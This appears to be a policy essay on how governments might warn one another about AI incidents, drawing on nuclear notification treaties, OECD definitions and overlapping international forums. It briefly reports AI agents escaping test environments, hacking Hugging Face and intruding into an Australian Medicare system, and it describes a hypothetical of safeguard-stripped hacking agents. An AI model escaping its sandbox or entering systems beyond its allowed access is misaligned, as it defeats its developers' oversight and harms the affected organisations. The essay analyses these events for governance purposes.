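Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget describes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

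No international AI forum had to act. The researchers knew whom to tell, and one group of maintainers could write a fix that worked equally well in China and the United States. Anyone could install it without first deciding who was to blame.

The leak also illustrates a risk of warning many people at once. If each recipient of a confidential warning has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten recipients and 87% with 100. For a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, a small technical group may be safer than a universal forum. Once attackers know about the flaw, secrecy protects much less and a wide warning is usually better.

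The PHP method works less well when there is nothing to patch. OpenAI's engineers could stop their own agent, but Australian officials also needed to know what it had seen and whether anyone had intended the intrusion. Only OpenAI could answer most of those questions.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have previously created a duty to warn other countries of an accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later.

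The duty to report begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety, even if no one has been hurt. Governments do not have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they may choose to.

The country responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected. The convention sets no deadline in hours. Each member must name a contact point that is available at all times.

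The initial notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The country must then promptly share its measurements, the protective steps it is taking, and what it knows about the likely cause, the quantity released and the weather. It sends updates as the situation changes. The IAEA passes the notice to other governments, so the country dealing with the accident does not have to contact each one.

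The convention's record is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the accident in March 2011, but many governments found it hard to judge the danger from the information they received. The original system had concentrated on notification and done less to help governments agree on what was happening. Governments later gave the IAEA a larger role in analysing an emergency and forecasting its effects.

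In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals in Russia. Russian authorities denied that their nuclear plant in the region was the source. A duty to notify is weak if the government concerned denies that anything happened, although independent monitoring still allowed other countries to detect the release.

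Nuclear alerts also show how parallel channels can conflict. The EU set up its own warning system in 1987. In June 2008 Slovenia used it to send a real alert about a coolant leak at the Krško power plant, but Slovenian officials mistakenly told Austria it was an exercise. The leak was harmless, but in a more serious accident the mistake could have left Austria without time to prepare.

AI incidents can be harder for other countries to detect than nuclear accidents. Fallout drifts over their detectors, but the best evidence of an AI incident may sit in one company's logs. A treaty modelled on the 1986 convention might not have covered the Medicare breach. Although the model had crossed a border, an American official could have argued that its effects were too minor to matter for Australia's safety. The treaty would need to require reporting whenever a developer loses control of a model, even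 if the model does little damage.

### What counts as an AI incident?

The OECD has the most developed definitions. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls an event an "incident" if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". By these definitions, the Medicare breach may have been only a hazard, unless entering a restricted system counts as harm.

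In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. The framework should help governments compare incidents and find patterns, but it was not designed for urgent alerts.

| Scheme | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 nuclear convention | An accident that may have significant effects across a border | "Forthwith" | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA |
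| US-China incident channel | Not public | Not public; Bessent expects swift notice | The other government |
| Paris Call | A serious incident | None | Other participants, presumably |
| G7 code of conduct | An incident, without a set threshold | None | Other developers, governments and researchers, as the company chooses |
| OECD framework | Actual or plausible harm | None | Whoever runs the reporting system that uses it |

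Of these voluntary AI schemes, the Paris Call is the closest to an alert network because it covers both governments and companies. The G7 code relies on developers to share what they know, and the OECD framework provides a common vocabulary. The three would fit together quite well if the same countries and companies used all of them and someone set a deadline.

### One incident, several forums

Imagine that a Chinese company publishes the weights of a capable model. Criminals download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it as a group of hacking agents on rented servers in Malaysia. The agents disable computers at a Dutch hospital, then move on to hospitals in Kenya.

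Dutch investigators find part of the agents' software and identify the model within twelve hours. The event is clearly an incident under the OECD's definitions, so officials know what to call it and what to record. The Netherlands has signed the Paris Call and could warn the other participants. One of them, Hugging Face, hosts downloadable models and could remove this one from its site. But the criminals already have their copy, and neither Malaysia nor Kenya has signed the Call.

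The G7 code does little here because, although it calls for developers to share information, this developer has not joined the scheme. The developer may not even know about the attack, since a company does not automatically receive usage data from copies of its open-weight model that others run. China, Malaysia and Kenya have signed the WAICO agreement, but WAICO has no known procedure for alerts.

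Washington might use its channel to Beijing. As Bessent describes it, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whether a Chinese company's model still counts as China's once others run an altered copy abroad. Bessent has also publicly blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks, so Chinese officials might take a request for help as an accusation. The Netherlands is not part of the channel and would have to persuade one of the two governments to raise the matter.

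The best option is probably for the Dutch cyber-response team to call its Malaysian counterpart, which can find the hosting company and have the servers shut down. If the agents start with 50 computers and the number doubles every six hours, they will control 800 after one day and 12,800 after two. If the warning took an extra day to pass through foreign ministries, there would be sixteen times as many computers to clean up.

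Kenya also needs a warning, and under current arrangements nobody has to send one. The nuclear convention places the duty to warn on the country responsible for the facility, but here that could mean China, where the developer is, or Malaysia, where the servers are. Both governments may still be unaware of the attack. For open-weight models, it would make more sense to give the duty to whichever government first identifies the danger. In this case, Dutch officials would send Kenya the agents' technical traces and a fingerprint of the model file, and leave the question of blame until later.

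## Can overlapping forums be made to work together?

If a single agency handled AI incidents, the Dutch officials in that example would at least know whom to call. Governments could found such an agency, or they could connect the forums they already have. Cihon and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020 without fully endorsing either. They thought a badly designed central organisation could be worse than fragmentation, and their main worry was that governments would commit to one.

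### One organisation or many?

A central organisation can have more influence than several small ones. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the WTO, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Without a central organisation, contradictory policies can last for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments promoted hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, as a replacement for ozone-depleting chemicals, and did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. AI governance has not produced a contradiction this serious, probably because there are so few international rules on AI.

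The argument about cost has held up best. In July 2026 alone, an official following AI could have attended the UN Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society in Geneva, then the World AI Conference and a meeting of APEC digital ministers in China. Poor countries cannot staff them all. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

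However, large organisations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated tariff cuts in eight months, while the Uruguay Round took 125 parties 91 months. The UN has been slow on AI too. Governments agreed to create the Dialogue in September 2024, and it first met about 21 months later. If the UN panel is right that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, that length increased by a factor of between eight and 38 in the meantime. But small groups can be slow too. The Network ran its first joint test in November 2024 and completed its first detailed guidance 20 months later.

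Cihon and colleagues expected a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Wide agreements on AI have indeed been weak, but so have narrow ones. The Paris Call began with few signatories and still set no deadlines. The number of participants is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Cihon and colleagues also suggested that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new organisation would only complicate an existing power struggle. An early example was the international panel on AI that Canada and France proposed in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD.

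Forum shopping has been less of a problem than feared, since governments have few binding rules to escape. Nobody has founded a central body, so it is too early to judge the warning that companies could capture one more easily and that its public failure would discredit later attempts.

Other scholars think having many institutions can be an advantage. Stewart Patrick made the case for "good enough" global governance in 2014. He and Emma Klein later applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a regime complex was more realistic than one all-purpose agency. Different tasks need different members, governments can try several approaches at once, and if one body fails, the others can carry on.

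The weakness of this view is that it relies on the institutions to sort out their own roles. Cihon and colleagues point out that the many trade agreements coalesced into the WTO only after decades of forum shopping and inaction. Chips and expertise are also concentrated in a few countries, which gives those countries unusual power over which AI forums succeed.

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, and whether they fill gaps in their collective coverage. By these tests, AI governance in late 2026 has little conflict and some coordination, but it does badly at filling gaps. The clearest gap is the lack of any duty to warn other countries about a runaway model. A central organisation would need American support to fill that gap, so for now it is more useful to ask how the existing bodies could be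 linked.

### Accepting another body's rules

Deference means that one organisation accepts another's authority to set a particular rule. The governments that created the WTO relied on the food-safety standards of the Codex Alimentarius, a body run by the UN's food and health agencies, instead of writing their own. A national food rule that conforms to those standards is presumed to comply with the WTO's agreement on food safety.

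Tyler Pratt studied deference between international organisations in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), using more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Organisations that deferred to one another were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of a subject. Efficiency was only part of the explanation, because deference also tended to preserve powerful members' influence.

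WAICO could defer to the Network by using its guidance on automated testing in training courses. The guidance is public, so the two bodies would not have to exchange anything confidential. The AIIB did something similar when it accepted the World Bank's safeguards on joint projects. China could probably block this in WAICO, and it has little reason to endorse rules from a group it cannot join. Guidance from an international standards body such as ISO, where Chinese and American experts both take part, would be easier for both sides to accept.

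When one body defers to another, the second body's work can also become more political. Once Codex standards mattered in trade disputes, governments fought harder over them. In 1995 Codex members approved limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29. The Network's members may find it easy to agree on testing methods partly because no regulator has to follow them.

### Dividing the work

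Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude (2014) explain how competing institutions can settle into separate roles without anyone planning it. Governments that belong to both suffer when the rules conflict, so they have a reason to push each institution towards different tasks.

Governments partly settled the dispute over plant genetic resources by making overlapping agreements compatible. In 2001 they adopted a treaty under the UN's food agency that gave breeders access to major crops, such as wheat and rice, on common terms. Countries still negotiate access to most other genetic resources individually under the Convention on Biological Diversity. A later protocol to that convention allows for specialised agreements like the crop treaty, so a researcher working with wheat does not have to satisfy two conflicting sets of rules.

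For AI, a reasonable division of responsibilities would be for WAICO to provide training, the Network to develop testing methods and the OECD to define incidents. The three would need to exchange little more than work plans and requests for help. For example, a Kenyan ministry that asked WAICO for advice on testing could receive the Network's guidance and a Chinese-funded course on how to use it.

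Gehring and Faude's mechanism is weak here, however, because Kenya is the only member of both WAICO and the Network. It should work better between WAICO and the UN, since every WAICO member also belongs to the UN. The leading members of either organisation could still block a division of labour by insisting on a broader role for their organisation. Kazakhstan's president already wants WAICO to shape the future of global AI, which is hard to reconcile with a role limited to running courses.

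### Coordinating without authority

In orchestration, an organisation that cannot give orders persuades others to pursue a common aim, usually by offering them recognition, information or money. Kenneth Abbott and colleagues developed the idea in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015).

In election monitoring, for example, the UN's electoral office worked with two American non-profits, the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, to bring monitoring organisations together. In 2005 more than twenty of them, including the European Commission and the Organization of American States, endorsed common principles on impartiality and methods, though the UN could not discipline any of them. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics whose monitors have often been lenient, did not endorse the principles, so governments could still look for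 friendly observers. But voters and journalists had a standard for judging those observers.

Tanner and colleagues report that one speaker at the Brookings forum said the UN's most plausible role in AI was as the conductor of an orchestra. The UN could ask the OECD, the Network, WAICO and the ITU to describe their work in a common format and say where they rely on one another's methods. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly proposes that the Dialogue produce a roadmap for global AI governance.

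No single country can veto a General Assembly resolution that asks for such reports, but any of the bodies could ignore the request. The UN also has little money to offer them. Diplomats at a February 2026 meeting warned strongly against duplicating existing forums, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Their warnings are an argument for asking the existing bodies to share their work before starting new programmes.

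### Letting outsiders into the room

Observer status lets an organisation attend another's meetings without voting. The observer hears about proposals early enough to point out conflicts, and can explain its own plans.

Even an attempt by one forum to observe another's meetings can fail. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked to observe the WTO council that oversees TRIPS and was still waiting after two decades. Admission requires consensus, and the United States was among the members that objected. Members that benefit from one set of rules may not want experts on the other set in the room.

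The ITU could ask to observe WAICO, and the Network could invite Chinese evaluators to a session on models with published weights. The United States would probably object to the second idea. Scientists from the UN panel might be more acceptable to both groups. They could attend WAICO and Network meetings and report where the two use the same word for different tests. This first step would take little effort, and it might make it easier for the two groups to recognize each other's tests later.

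### Two scientific reports

In scientific assessment, governments have gone furthest towards a common basis for their forums. They can now draw on two major reports: the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From governments at the Bletchley summit | From the UN General Assembly |
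| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Authors | About 100 experts, advised by nominees of some 30 governments | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities and risks in seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
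| Main audience | Summit governments | All UN members, through the Dialogue |

The findings are similar where the subjects overlap. Tanner and colleagues report that both cover labour-market disruption, biological risks and threats to individual autonomy, along with present harms such as cyberattacks and deepfake harassment. Both also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model, and both describe the same dilemma: if policymakers wait for clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

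This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, because Bengio has a role in both and they rely on much of the same research. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues also argued in July that the UN panel's report had not established the panel's independence.

A second report makes selective citation easier. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of understating a particular risk. A government looking for an excuse to do nothing has a 10% chance of finding one in a single report and a 19% chance of finding one in either of two independent reports. But the chance that both understate the risk is only 1%, so a reader who checks both is much less likely to be misled. If the authors share blind spots, as these may, a second report does less to protect that reader but is also less likely to give the government an excuse it didn't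 already have.

Governments are probably more likely to choose between the two reports' priorities than between contradictory facts, and they can do so while quoting both reports accurately. A government that wants help with computing power can cite the UN panel on the AI divide, which the panel attributes to unequal capacity to influence AI as well as unequal access. A government that wants stricter testing can cite the Safety Report's longer discussion of dangerous capabilities.

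The two reports are worth keeping as long as they do different jobs. The Safety Report can go into more technical detail, while the UN panel has a wider audience and has begun to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. A September brief described how OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Shared definitions and a short joint note on any disagreement could discourage selective citation. Participants at the United Nations Foundation's meeting similarly recommended that the UN panel state its internal disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them.

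Shared evidence does not oblige anyone to act on it. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026 and reportedly did not endorse that month's edition of the Safety Report, although it had supported the first edition.

### A global framework within a year?

Guterres wants governments to go beyond shared evidence. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked them to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework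 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the proposal to build their own safety institutions, but that it was not a treaty or regulation (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

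The timetable is awkward. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen a successor when he made the call. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, six months before his deadline. The General Assembly could extend the mandate, perhaps when governments review the Global Digital Compact at about the same time. Otherwise, the main forum for negotiating the framework could expire before the framework is finished.

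American opposition is a larger problem. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but Chinese support cannot give inspectors access to American companies.

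Disagreement has other sources besides the United States. On 25 November a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* describes a fairly modest text that affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU objected, and the EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.

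If governments divide over a text like that, they are unlikely to agree on independent oversight within a year. But the vote is a poor measure of support for AI safety. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft although it had helped launch a call, now signed by 32 states, for control of frontier models. Zambia, a WAICO signatory, abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

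The UN could still assemble a voluntary framework from existing work. It could combine the Network's testing guidance, the OECD's incident definitions and advice on setting up national response teams, then help countries apply them. Governments could use the result of this orchestration whether or not the United States endorsed it. But the oversight Guterres wants would require evaluators to have access to models that companies and their home governments control.

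Countries that buy AI could try to get that access by making it a condition of sale. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. The EU is a large enough market to make such demands, but Barbados probably is not, and a company could stop selling there. Even if Barbados gained the power to cut off a model, officials would need a trustworthy warning to know when to use it.
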